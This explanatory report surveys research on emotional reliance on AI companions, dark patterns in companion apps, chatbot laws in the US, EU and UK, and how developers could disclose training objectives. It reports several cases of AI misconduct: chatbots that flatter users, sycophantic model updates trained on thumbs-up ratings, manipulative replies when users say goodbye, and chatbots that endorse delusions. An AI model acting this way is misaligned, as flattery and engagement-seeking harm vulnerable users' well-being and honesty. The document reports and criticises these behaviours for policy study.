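A trial by MIT and OpenAI suggests that personal conversations can shift where people look for support, even if nobody has tuned the chatbot to be affectionate. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the personal group, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%.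 In the open-ended group, the preference for humans fell by 5.4% and the preference for AI rose by 9.5%, while the non-personal group showed almost no change.

Shi and colleagues conclude that people can gradually come to rely on a general-purpose chatbot without looking for a companion. But people's survey answers may not predict whom they will turn to in a crisis. A greater preference for AI might also be reasonable if the conversations had gone well. The experiment tests the effect of talking to a chatbot about personal matters, not the effect of sycophancy or training for engagement.

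### Loneliness and well-being

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) say that a companion harms someone who would have been better off without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Their paper sets out hypotheses, for example that people suffer because a relationship with a companion has no natural end. Their definition of harm also helps to explain why trials are hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues' trial mainly compares one design with another, while much of the public debate is about whether people would be better off with no companion.

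In that comparison between designs, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no measurable effect on well-being. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was therefore large enough to rule out all but small average effects, good or bad. Warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

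The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was better off. They suggest that the personal group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. That comparison is weaker than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of conversations.

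The trial's main limitation is that its daily sessions lasted only ten minutes. That leaves plenty of time for friends, so the results are weak evidence of how a companion affects someone who uses it for two hours a day. The averages may also miss rare but serious harm, such as the deaths alleged in lawsuits.

The MIT and OpenAI trial compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, as well as the three types of conversation. Reports of its results have become more cautious since it first appeared. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) linked voice to better well-being after accounting for how long people used the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk after being assigned to a group, so adjusting for time partly undoes the randomization. The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects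 of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use.

The remaining finding was that participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every group. This is a correlation. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but people who were becoming lonely for other reasons may also have turned to the chatbot more. Participants were somewhat less lonely on average after the four weeks, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so this does not show a benefit either. Average dependence was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

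Phang and colleagues found a similar link with heavy use among ordinary ChatGPT users. They used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, and they surveyed 4,076 users. Most of the conversations they sampled were neutral or practical, and a small group of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In the survey, people who used the voice mode very heavily were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality. OpenAI had access to data that outside researchers could not have collected, but only people who chose to answer a pop-up took the survey, and the classifiers make mistakes. The data also can't show whether ChatGPT caused these people's attachment or people who form attachments easily use it more.

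Longer studies follow people who choose how much to use a chatbot. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) describes a year-long survey of adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered up to four surveys about their social use of chatbots and how isolated they felt. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show which change came first, but they can't rule out a third cause, such as a breakup that first leads someone to a chatbot and later makes them lonelier. Only 979 participants completed all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

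The risk may depend on who the user is. A Stanford study of Character.AI users suggests that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with few friends and relatives to rely on, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). People's stated motives also described their use poorly. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that just under 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but about half described them with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers did not assign anyone to use Character.AI, so the result may be partly explained by why lonely people seek it out.

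Other researchers find benefits. Shi and colleagues cite work by De Freitas and colleagues whose title states that AI companions reduce loneliness, and a study of students on chatbots, loneliness and suicide prevention. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that used social media data to approximate an experiment and found both effects. Kirk and colleagues' results could explain how both can be true. Someone who feels better after each conversation will reasonably say that the chatbot helps, even if a month of conversations leaves their well-being unchanged.

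*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, distinguishes risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from those they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as reasons to audit companies and hypotheses to test, not as established harms to the population. The trials seem to warrant similar caution. They give regulators reason to look for long-term harm but do not yet establish how common it is or how much of it comes from sycophancy.

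### Companion apps and their most attached users

Commercial companion apps do more to keep people's attention than any chatbot in these trials. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script in each app, from signing up to canceling a paid subscription, while others recorded any "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer users into benefiting the company at their own expense. They also left each app unused for 4 hours and then 25 hours to see whether it sent notifications.

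All five apps contained substantial dark patterns. Eighty-seven cases involved false, hidden or delayed information. HiWaifu suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat, and Linky sent unprompted messages and offered slot-machine games. Replika kept a diary for its character, which gave the impression that the character had a life while the app was closed.

Some of the pressure comes during the conversation. Rauh and colleagues cite work by De Freitas and colleagues, who observed chatbots responding manipulatively when users said goodbye. A regulator can prohibit such tactics without knowing how the company trained its model. But the evaluation of the five apps documents their behavior without measuring how much longer people stay because of it.

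In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied users' dependence on AI companions by searching 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities and extracting 8,207 descriptions of interactions with a companion. They sorted these by the role the companion played and looked for six signs of behavioral addiction, such as anxiety after quitting or repeated failure to quit.

When the chatbot acted as a romantic partner, the signs included using it to manage one's mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Damage to offline relationships and personal goals appeared more often when the companion acted as a coach (25%) or a guardian (19%). If this pattern holds, a rule that covers only romantic or sexual companions would miss some of the people whose lives are most disrupted. The posts also mention slightly more benefits (11,245) than harms (10,852), and 73% of the interactions included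 support.

These percentages describe Reddit posts, not companion users in general. The researchers inferred signs of addiction from the text and did not diagnose anyone. Their sample from the Character.AI community included only highly upvoted posts, which may favor dramatic stories. People who post about their companions are also probably more attached to them than most users are.

In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, 20 long-term users of AI companions recognized dangers such as emotional dependence but kept using them and tried to manage the risk through self-control. Most wanted neither a ban nor an unregulated market. They had all volunteered through Reddit groups about AI companionship, so people who had quit because of a bad experience were probably underrepresented.

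*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on chatbot conversations with people who have delusions, reports that conversations tend to continue when the chatbot endorses a delusion or tells the user that they have a special importance. Such statements may keep people talking, but a long conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to make such statements. Testing this by assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that confirms their delusions would be unethical.

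### Evidence on minors

None of these experiments tested minors. Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults, and the average participant in Cheng and colleagues' experiments was 38. Laws that single out children therefore rely on extrapolation from adults, surveys of how young people use chatbots, and individual cases.

In Common Sense Media's poll of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, which Rauh and colleagues cite, 52% used AI companions regularly, and about a third had chosen to discuss something serious with one instead of a person. These figures show how many teenagers could be affected, but not whether those who confide in a chatbot are avoiding a parent or have nobody else to ask.

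Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study of adolescents who posted about their dependence on AI companions in Reddit's Character.AI community. Such posts show that some teenagers feel unable to stop using companions, but not how many, and researchers must rely on the ages posters give.

In an exploratory analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants were slightly more likely to be emotionally dependent on the chatbot after four weeks, although Kirk and colleagues found that younger adults were more likely to use AI for companionship.

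## The chatbot laws and the systems they cover

Legislators have passed companion chatbot laws without waiting for experiments on minors. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve American states with such laws at the start of September 2026. California and New York have since each added a second law that is aimed at children and much more detailed than the first.

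Each of these laws has to define the systems it covers, and feed regulation was little help. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, for example, defines feeds by how they rank posts, so its definition can't cover a chatbot. Legislators therefore had to write new definitions, which differ greatly.

### The main laws and proposals

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
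|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | AI companions, for users of any age | Attorney general | $15,000 per day |
| New York's S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Most chatbots, if the user is a minor or the operator has not checked the user's age | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots, for users of any age | Injured users, through lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
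| California's Adam's Law | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Companion chatbots, mainly those open to children | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation; actual damages in private suits |
| Ten other state laws | Hawaii's in force; nine start in 2027 | Companion chatbots or, in five states, any chatbot that simulates human conversation | Varies | Varies |
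| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal of 17 September 2026 | AI companions and general chatbots accessible to minors | AI Act authorities | 6% of global revenue, at least for large platforms |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Chatbots that let users share content with each other or that search the web | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
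| Australia's online safety codes | In force for chatbots since March 2026 | Companions and other chatbots that could expose children to sexual or self-harm material | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million |

The European Commission's Digital Fairness Act (DFA), proposed on 11 November 2026, deals with unfair commercial practices, including addictive design. Consumer law generally applies to any business that deals with consumers, whatever its technology, so scope should be less of a problem for the DFA. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI. The draft applied to services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally.

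New York's 2025 law requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to interrupt long sessions with notifications, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). S9051B goes further by barring operators from giving minors any of twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery and claims to have human emotions.

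The start date of S9051B is in some doubt. The bill text (New York State Senate, *S. 9051-B*, 2026) gives 1 January 2027, as do three news reports from the day of the signing: Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), for the Associated Press; Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026), for Newsday; and LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, for a privacy professionals' association. But Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, and notes that the governor issued an approval memo with the bill. New York governors often use these memos to record amendments that the legislature has agreed to pass the following year. The date could therefore still change, but operators should plan for 1 January.

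For the first six months of 2027, California's chatbot statutes will give children fewer specific protections than they do now. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's special rules for minors, such as a break reminder every three hours, and replaces them with stricter ones. In the statute's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the repeal has no delayed start, so it takes effect when the law does, on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. Operators must start determining users' ages in January, or treat everyone as a child, but most of the protections that depend on age will not yet apply.

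### What a violation can cost

The two new American laws calculate penalties differently. If an operator intentionally fails to take a measure that Adam's Law requires, and this affects 1,000 children, a California prosecutor could seek up to $15 million, or $5 million if the operator was only negligent. In New York, the total would depend on what counts as one violation, which S9051B does not define. For a chatbot that flattered each of 1,000 minors ten times, the maximum would be $25 million if a court counted each child as one violation and $250 million if it counted each reply.

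Only the attorney general can enforce S9051B. According to Bot Mutiny, an earlier version would have let injured users sue for punitive damages. Adam's Law lets a harmed child or a parent sue over violations of its main design and safety rules, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Few remedies in these laws apply so directly to the trained model. But the order depends on how the company got the data, so a company would not face one merely for training a flattering chatbot on thumbs-up ratings it had collected lawfully.

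### The European rules

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, found that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions, although several general laws could apply.

The most relevant part of the AI Act is Article 5, which prohibits certain harmful uses of AI. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, as the children's rights group 5Rights explains in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*. A ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images followed on 2 December 2026, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary of recent amendments by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The same amendments postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027.

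*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which students at Sciences Po produced with the European consumer organization BEUC, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against companions because it is uncertain which of their practices count as manipulative or deceptive. An operator can argue, for example, that the customer wanted a warm manner.

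The KIDS Act would explicitly regulate chatbots. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents it as protection from both risky digital services and AI systems. Reports differ on who would have to comply. *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* (LaCasse) reports fines of up to 6% of global revenue and describes the duties as applying to very large online platforms, the DSA's term for the biggest ones. But *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) reports that Article 14, which covers chatbots, exempts micro and small companies only from monitoring after release. They wouldn't need an exemption if the article applied only to very large platforms, so small companion apps are probably covered too. The 6% maximum fine matches the DSA's and may not apply to these apps.

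### Does the Digital Services Act reach a chatbot?

The DSA regulates companies according to the kind of service they provide. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information at users' request and makes it available to the public. Ordinary chat with ChatGPT does not fit this definition because the conversations are private, but other parts of a chatbot product might. Character.AI, for example, lets people publish characters for others to talk to. A regulator could treat that public catalog as a platform, but this would not give it any power over the conversations.

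A chatbot could also count as a search engine, which the DSA defines as a service that searches, in principle, all websites in response to a query on any subject. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up online, but not when it answers from what it learned in training. OpenAI reported that about 120.4 million people a month in the EU used ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million for a very large search engine. The strictest duties begin only once the Commission has designated a service. After OpenAI published the figure, the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

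The search engine category fits chatbots poorly. Very large search engines have the same risk assessment duties as very large platforms, but Article 28, the DSA's general duty to protect minors, applies only to online platforms (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). It is also unclear whether a conversation about loneliness would count as part of a search engine if the chatbot never searched for anything.

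The DSA applies most clearly when a company builds a chatbot into a social network, because the platform's duties extend to the features it adds. The European Commission warns in its guidelines on Article 28 that chatbots and companions integrated into platforms may worsen existing risks to minors and create new ones. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service.

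The same model can therefore be subject to the DSA when it is built into a social network but largely outside the law's scope when it is offered as a separate app. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* places standalone chatbots in a gray area under both the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. Yet people commonly use embedded chatbots, general-purpose chatbots and dedicated companions alike for companionship and emotional support, according to Olunrewaju's *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*.

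*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds that gives some idea of what this boundary leaves out. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 23% regularly used AI embedded in social media, and 40% used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. Across all ages surveyed, 57% of embedded AI users, 59% of companion users and 45% of general-purpose chatbot users felt they spent too much time on these tools. These figures reflect children's own impressions and do not measure addiction, but they suggest that embedded chatbots resemble companions in this respect. The figure for general-purpose chatbots is lower, but the difference is too small to justify leaving them unregulated.

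### Three ways to define a chatbot

California's definition depends on what a system can do, whether or not the company sells it as a companion. Both SB 243 and Adam's Law apply to an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. Two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and standalone voice assistants. Adam's Law also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff.

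New York's S9051B defines the systems it covers by the form of the interaction. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes practically every modern chatbot. Its scope therefore depends mostly on its exemptions. A chatbot is exempt if a business uses it internally, or if it serves only for customer service or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance" and cannot respond on other topics.

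This is a deliberate change from New York's 2025 law, which applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026), that law also exempts efficiency and research tools. The maker of a general assistant could therefore argue that its product is exempt. Under S9051B, that argument fails if the assistant can also talk about the user's day.

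The EU KIDS Act has separate categories for AI companions and "general conversational chatbots". Roeingh finds that the distinction has little legal effect because Article 14 imposes the same duties on both. That may be an advantage, since a company gains nothing by relabeling its companion as an assistant, and a regulator does not have to decide which it is. Roeingh still expects it to be hard to predict whether a product falls into either category at all.

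Other legislators have based their definitions on intent. Bills modeled on the federal GUARD Act apply to chatbots that the developer designed or marketed to simulate a relationship, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This test is easy for companies to understand, but it would not cover the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for emotional support.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to four kinds of chatbot. No court has yet interpreted these definitions, and the KIDS Act may change before it becomes law.

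| | California | New York's S9051B | EU KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant used as a friend | Probably in scope | In scope | In scope if minors can access it |
| Homework tutor | In scope if it can also provide companionship | Probably in scope, unless it handles only schoolwork and counts as a research aid | Uncertain if it handles only schoolwork |
| Customer service bot | Exempt if that is its only use | Exempt only if it can't discuss anything else | Probably outside if it discusses only one business |
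| Bot inside a messaging app | Same test as for a standalone bot | Same test as for a standalone bot | In scope, with extra rules if the app is also a social network |

**A general assistant used as a friend.** All three definitions are broad enough to include ChatGPT when a lonely teenager confides in it, though California's leaves the most room for dispute. Eichen and Leong interpret "sustain a relationship" as requiring the chatbot to recall past interactions. Under that interpretation, an operator that removed memory for everyone could argue that its assistant no longer qualified. Turning memory off by default for children, as Adam's Law requires, should not have that effect, because the system would still be capable of remembering. But memory may be a poor test, since it made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

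A homework tutor that discusses only algebra probably can't meet anyone's social needs, so California's definition would leave it out. A tutor with a name and a personality that asks how the student's week went could be covered. The exemption for colleges would not apply to a school or a company that sells tutoring to families.

New York's exemptions do not mention education. A tutor that handles only schoolwork might qualify as "research or technical assistance", but one that also chats would not. S9051B prohibits a chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with a minor or is an authority figure, so a covered tutor could not introduce itself as the child's teacher. The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), which has not become law, would remove the doubt by including tutoring in its definition of a companion chatbot. Companies would then know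 that their tutors are covered, but the definition would also include a simple spelling program.

California's SB 243 exempts customer service bots, but *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter, warned that it could still cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes. A bot that an airline uses only to change bookings should nevertheless be exempt.

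In New York, the airline would have to show that its bot is "unable" to respond on other topics. Many companies build these bots on general-purpose models and instruct them to stay on the subject, but customers can sometimes get them to write a poem or give relationship advice. A strict court could decide that such a bot was able to respond on other topics and was therefore not exempt. The airline could still offer it to minors if it had none of the twelve prohibited features. That would be manageable for a bot that changes bookings, but the ban on "personal opinions" might apply to one that recommends a hotel.

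The Business Council of New York State argued that the definition was too broad and that the bill would effectively keep minors from using increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. S9051B bans particular features rather than chatbots themselves, so minors will lose access only if companies find it cheaper to exclude them than to remove the features. Companies that offer general assistants might do so, because it is hard to keep a model that discusses everything from ever flattering a user or expressing an opinion.

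**A bot inside a messaging app.** The California and New York definitions apply wherever the chatbot appears, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its companion from a separate app into a chat window. It can be less clear who the operator is. Adam's Law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. If an independent developer offers a bot through someone else's messaging app, that definition covers the developer and arguably the app's owner.

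In Europe, where a bot appears matters more. The DSA's platform rules generally don't apply to private messages, so a bot that answers only in private chats could fall outside them. Article 14 of the KIDS Act would apply to the bot itself. It would also bar social networks, video-sharing platforms and games from activating embedded bots automatically, displaying them prominently or encouraging minors to use them. An app that offers only private messaging does not clearly fall into any of these three categories.

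For products that combine messaging with a public feed, such as Snapchat, the KIDS Act would have DSA authorities oversee the social network and AI Act authorities oversee the chatbot. Galissaire points out that the proposal calls for the authorities to coordinate, since several laws may apply to the same feature. If Snapchat recommended My AI to a child who then became attached to it, each authority would be responsible for part of the problem.

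## Disclosing what a chatbot is trained to maximize

The mildest requirement a law can impose on a chatbot it covers is disclosure. A company can describe what it trains a chatbot to maximize, just as a platform can describe how it ranks posts. The feed rules show that such a description can easily leave out the objective.

### The rule for feeds

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain and intelligible language. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these parameters must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user.

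The explanation covers how the recommender system works in general. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) contrasts this with the rule for advertisements, which platforms must explain individually. Platforms also don't have to list every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields, which gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. Freshfields adds that the duty to include the explanation in the terms and conditions does not apply to search engines. Designating ChatGPT's search function as a very large search engine would therefore not impose this duty.

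"Parameter" is a poor word for a law to use, because to an engineer it usually means one of the numbers a model learns, and a large recommender system can have billions of them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) pointed out, when the DSA was still a proposal, that it was unclear what a "main parameter" was. The DSA also requires reasons for the parameters' relative importance. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) observes that this suggests a person chose the weights by some logical process, when software may have derived them from statistical correlations. X's auditor later met this difficulty, writing that the reasons "may not be static or continuous" because of the kind of models X uses.

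### What platforms have disclosed

That remark comes from the first round of DSA audits, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares. Snap defined main parameters as the "primary factors determining output" and TikTok as "broad categories of signals". Google and X gave their auditors no definition.

TikTok's categories were information about the user, the content and the user's interactions, which are all inputs. A platform could truthfully list them whether it ranked videos by predicted watch time or by whether people would later say the video was worth their time. So under TikTok's reading, a platform can comply with Article 27 without naming its objective. The code X has published for its feed is far more informative about what the feed optimizes for.

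Platforms also vary in how much detail they disclose. Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, compared Instagram and TikTok in 2024. Instagram had published a card for each of its recommender systems detailing the signals it used, and TikTok described its parameters in its Help Centre. Both companies' terms and conditions only linked to these explanations, which may itself breach Article 27. Reviglio and Fabbri saw a risk of "transparency washing", because the platforms explained their parameters without letting users change them. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) found that TikTok did not adequately document the searches it suggests alongside videos.

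Explanations can also be false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the reasons TikTok gives for showing individual videos. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. These explanations weren't Article 27 disclosures, but the finding is a reason to be wary of treating a company's description of its own algorithm as evidence.

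Few users are likely to notice such errors. Article 27 puts the explanation in the terms and conditions, which most people neither read nor understand, according to *Terms and Conditions of Online Platforms*, a thesis on the DSA. *Mysterious and Manipulative Black Boxes* (2023) also expresses doubt that a few vague sentences about main parameters would educate or empower anyone.

### An equivalent for chatbots

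A useful chatbot disclosure would have to describe the objective itself. A single formula would not be enough, because developers build up the objective over several stages of training and testing. The table lists five things a developer could disclose, each with a case from earlier research or events in which it mattered.

| Item | What the developer would state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback signals | Which reactions from users or paid raters enter training, and why the developer chose them | Meta chose Love reactions partly because they predicted retention |
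| Weights | How much each signal counts | Raising the weight on Love from 0.1 to 0.3 turned a 4% loss of helpfulness into a 16% loss |
| Instructions to raters | The question raters answer and the guidelines they follow | Meta asked annotators to pick the more engaging reply for its AI characters |
| Reward model tests | How the reward model scores flattering and candid replies to the same prompts | Public reward models favored agreement with the user on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts |
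| Launch metrics | Which results decide whether a new version replaces the old one | OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update after users in an A/B test seemed to like it |

Weights are the hardest of these to interpret. A weight of 0.3 could dominate training or hardly affect it, depending on how widely each score varies. A more informative measure would be how often removing a signal changes which of two replies scores higher.

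Some developers also use an AI model to judge replies during training. The instructions for that model would then belong in the disclosure along with those for human raters.

### The AI Act's confidential version

European law already requires part of this. Under *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's training process, including "what the model is designed to optimise for". If the model poses systemic risk, the documentation must also cover evaluation results and, where applicable, alignment and fine-tuning. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

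*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains that the documentation stating what a model is trained to maximize is confidential, and that providers give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, only on request. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is meant to help authors and other rights holders find out whether someone has infringed their rights.

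A voluntary code of practice shows how much detail regulators can expect. Its transparency chapter contains a *Model Documentation Form* with an entry, recommended to be 400 words, in which the provider describes the main stages of training and what the model is meant to optimize. The AI Office and national authorities can request this entry if they state a legal basis and a purpose and strictly need it for their work. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it.

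The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (ten passes through the data) to align it with human values and make it more useful. This doesn't identify whose preferences the developer used or what question those people answered. Meta could have described its training on Love reactions in much the same way.

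Other entries could fill some of the gaps. In one, the provider gives the reasons behind key design choices in about 200 words, and in another it explains how it obtained, selected and annotated its data in about 300. A third has a checkbox for "user data", which downstream companies do see, but a tick could mean that the provider used old conversations, thumbs-up ratings or both. No entry covers which metrics the provider uses to decide on a launch.

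The documentation also covers only the model, but the objective may be set elsewhere in the product. A company that used a separate model to choose among finished replies, as Chai did, might describe its chatbot accurately without mentioning engagement. A companion company that builds on another developer's model cannot learn from the form what that developer rewarded in training.

### What developers publish voluntarily

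Some developers tell the public more than the law requires. OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) about three months after the GPT-4o episode. The company writes that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came to do. It says it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

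Return visits are a measure of retention, so OpenAI has partly disclosed a success metric. The disclosure would be more useful if OpenAI had explained whether retention affects training, launch decisions or only business reports. The company also says it "changed how we use feedback" after the sycophantic update, but does not explain how.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a much longer public description of how its models should behave. The software developer Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI Model Spec, May 2024 edition* that the first edition served as guidelines for RLHF. The Spec now includes a commitment about objectives, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarizes as an intention to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out training a chatbot simply to keep people talking, but it leaves OpenAI to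 decide which time is beneficial, the same judgment that Kleinberg and colleagues' party host gets wrong.

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's interest. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, but someone who comes to Claude for emotional support should have other sources of support too.

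The constitution is more directly connected to training than most such documents. Fortune (2026) reports that during training the model uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own responses, so Anthropic does not rely only on human feedback. Readers still can't tell how much weight human feedback carries, or whether any of it comes from users. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues also object that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend tying those terms to human rights law.

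### Intended behavior and rewarded behavior

Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe the replies a company wants. Training reinforces the replies that score highly, and these can differ from the ones described because someone has to turn the description into examples, ratings or instructions for a grader. OpenAI had published its Model Spec almost a year before the GPT-4o update, and the company still added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

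OpenAI acknowledges this limitation. It calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the exact training recipe, which may change while the desired behavior stays the same. It also explains why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a new edition, teach the wrong behavior by accident or fail to cover unusual situations, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere.

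OpenAI has measured how often its models follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec, with another model grading the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts were mostly simple everyday requests, and Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise.

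Anthropic studied 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Its automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A company can therefore publish a sincere rule against sycophancy and still find sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations on a sensitive subject.

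Behavior documents give outsiders a standard to test against. *SpecEval* (2025) evaluates how well models follow their own developers' guidelines, which researchers can do without access to the training data. But if a test finds a discrepancy, the document won't show which reward caused it.

### One disclosure, two chatbots

Even a disclosure about rewards can leave out what matters most. Suppose the maker of an invented companion called Juniper publishes this:

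> We train Juniper on comparisons by paid reviewers, who choose the reply that better supports the user. We do not train on thumbs up, message counts or return visits. We test every version for sycophancy. We release a new version only if our reviewers prefer it to the old one.

This is more specific than the sample answer in the Code of Practice form, and most people would find it reassuring. Suppose a user tells Juniper she would rather stay home and chat than go to a friend's birthday party. Juniper could welcome her company or encourage her to go.

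Perhaps 70% of reviewers would choose the welcoming reply if the maker recruited them from the app's most devoted users, but perhaps only 30% would if it recruited former counselors. In both cases, every reviewer sincerely picks the reply that seems more supportive. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the welcoming reply would score 0.85 points higher than the other reply with devoted users as reviewers and 0.85 points lower with counselors.

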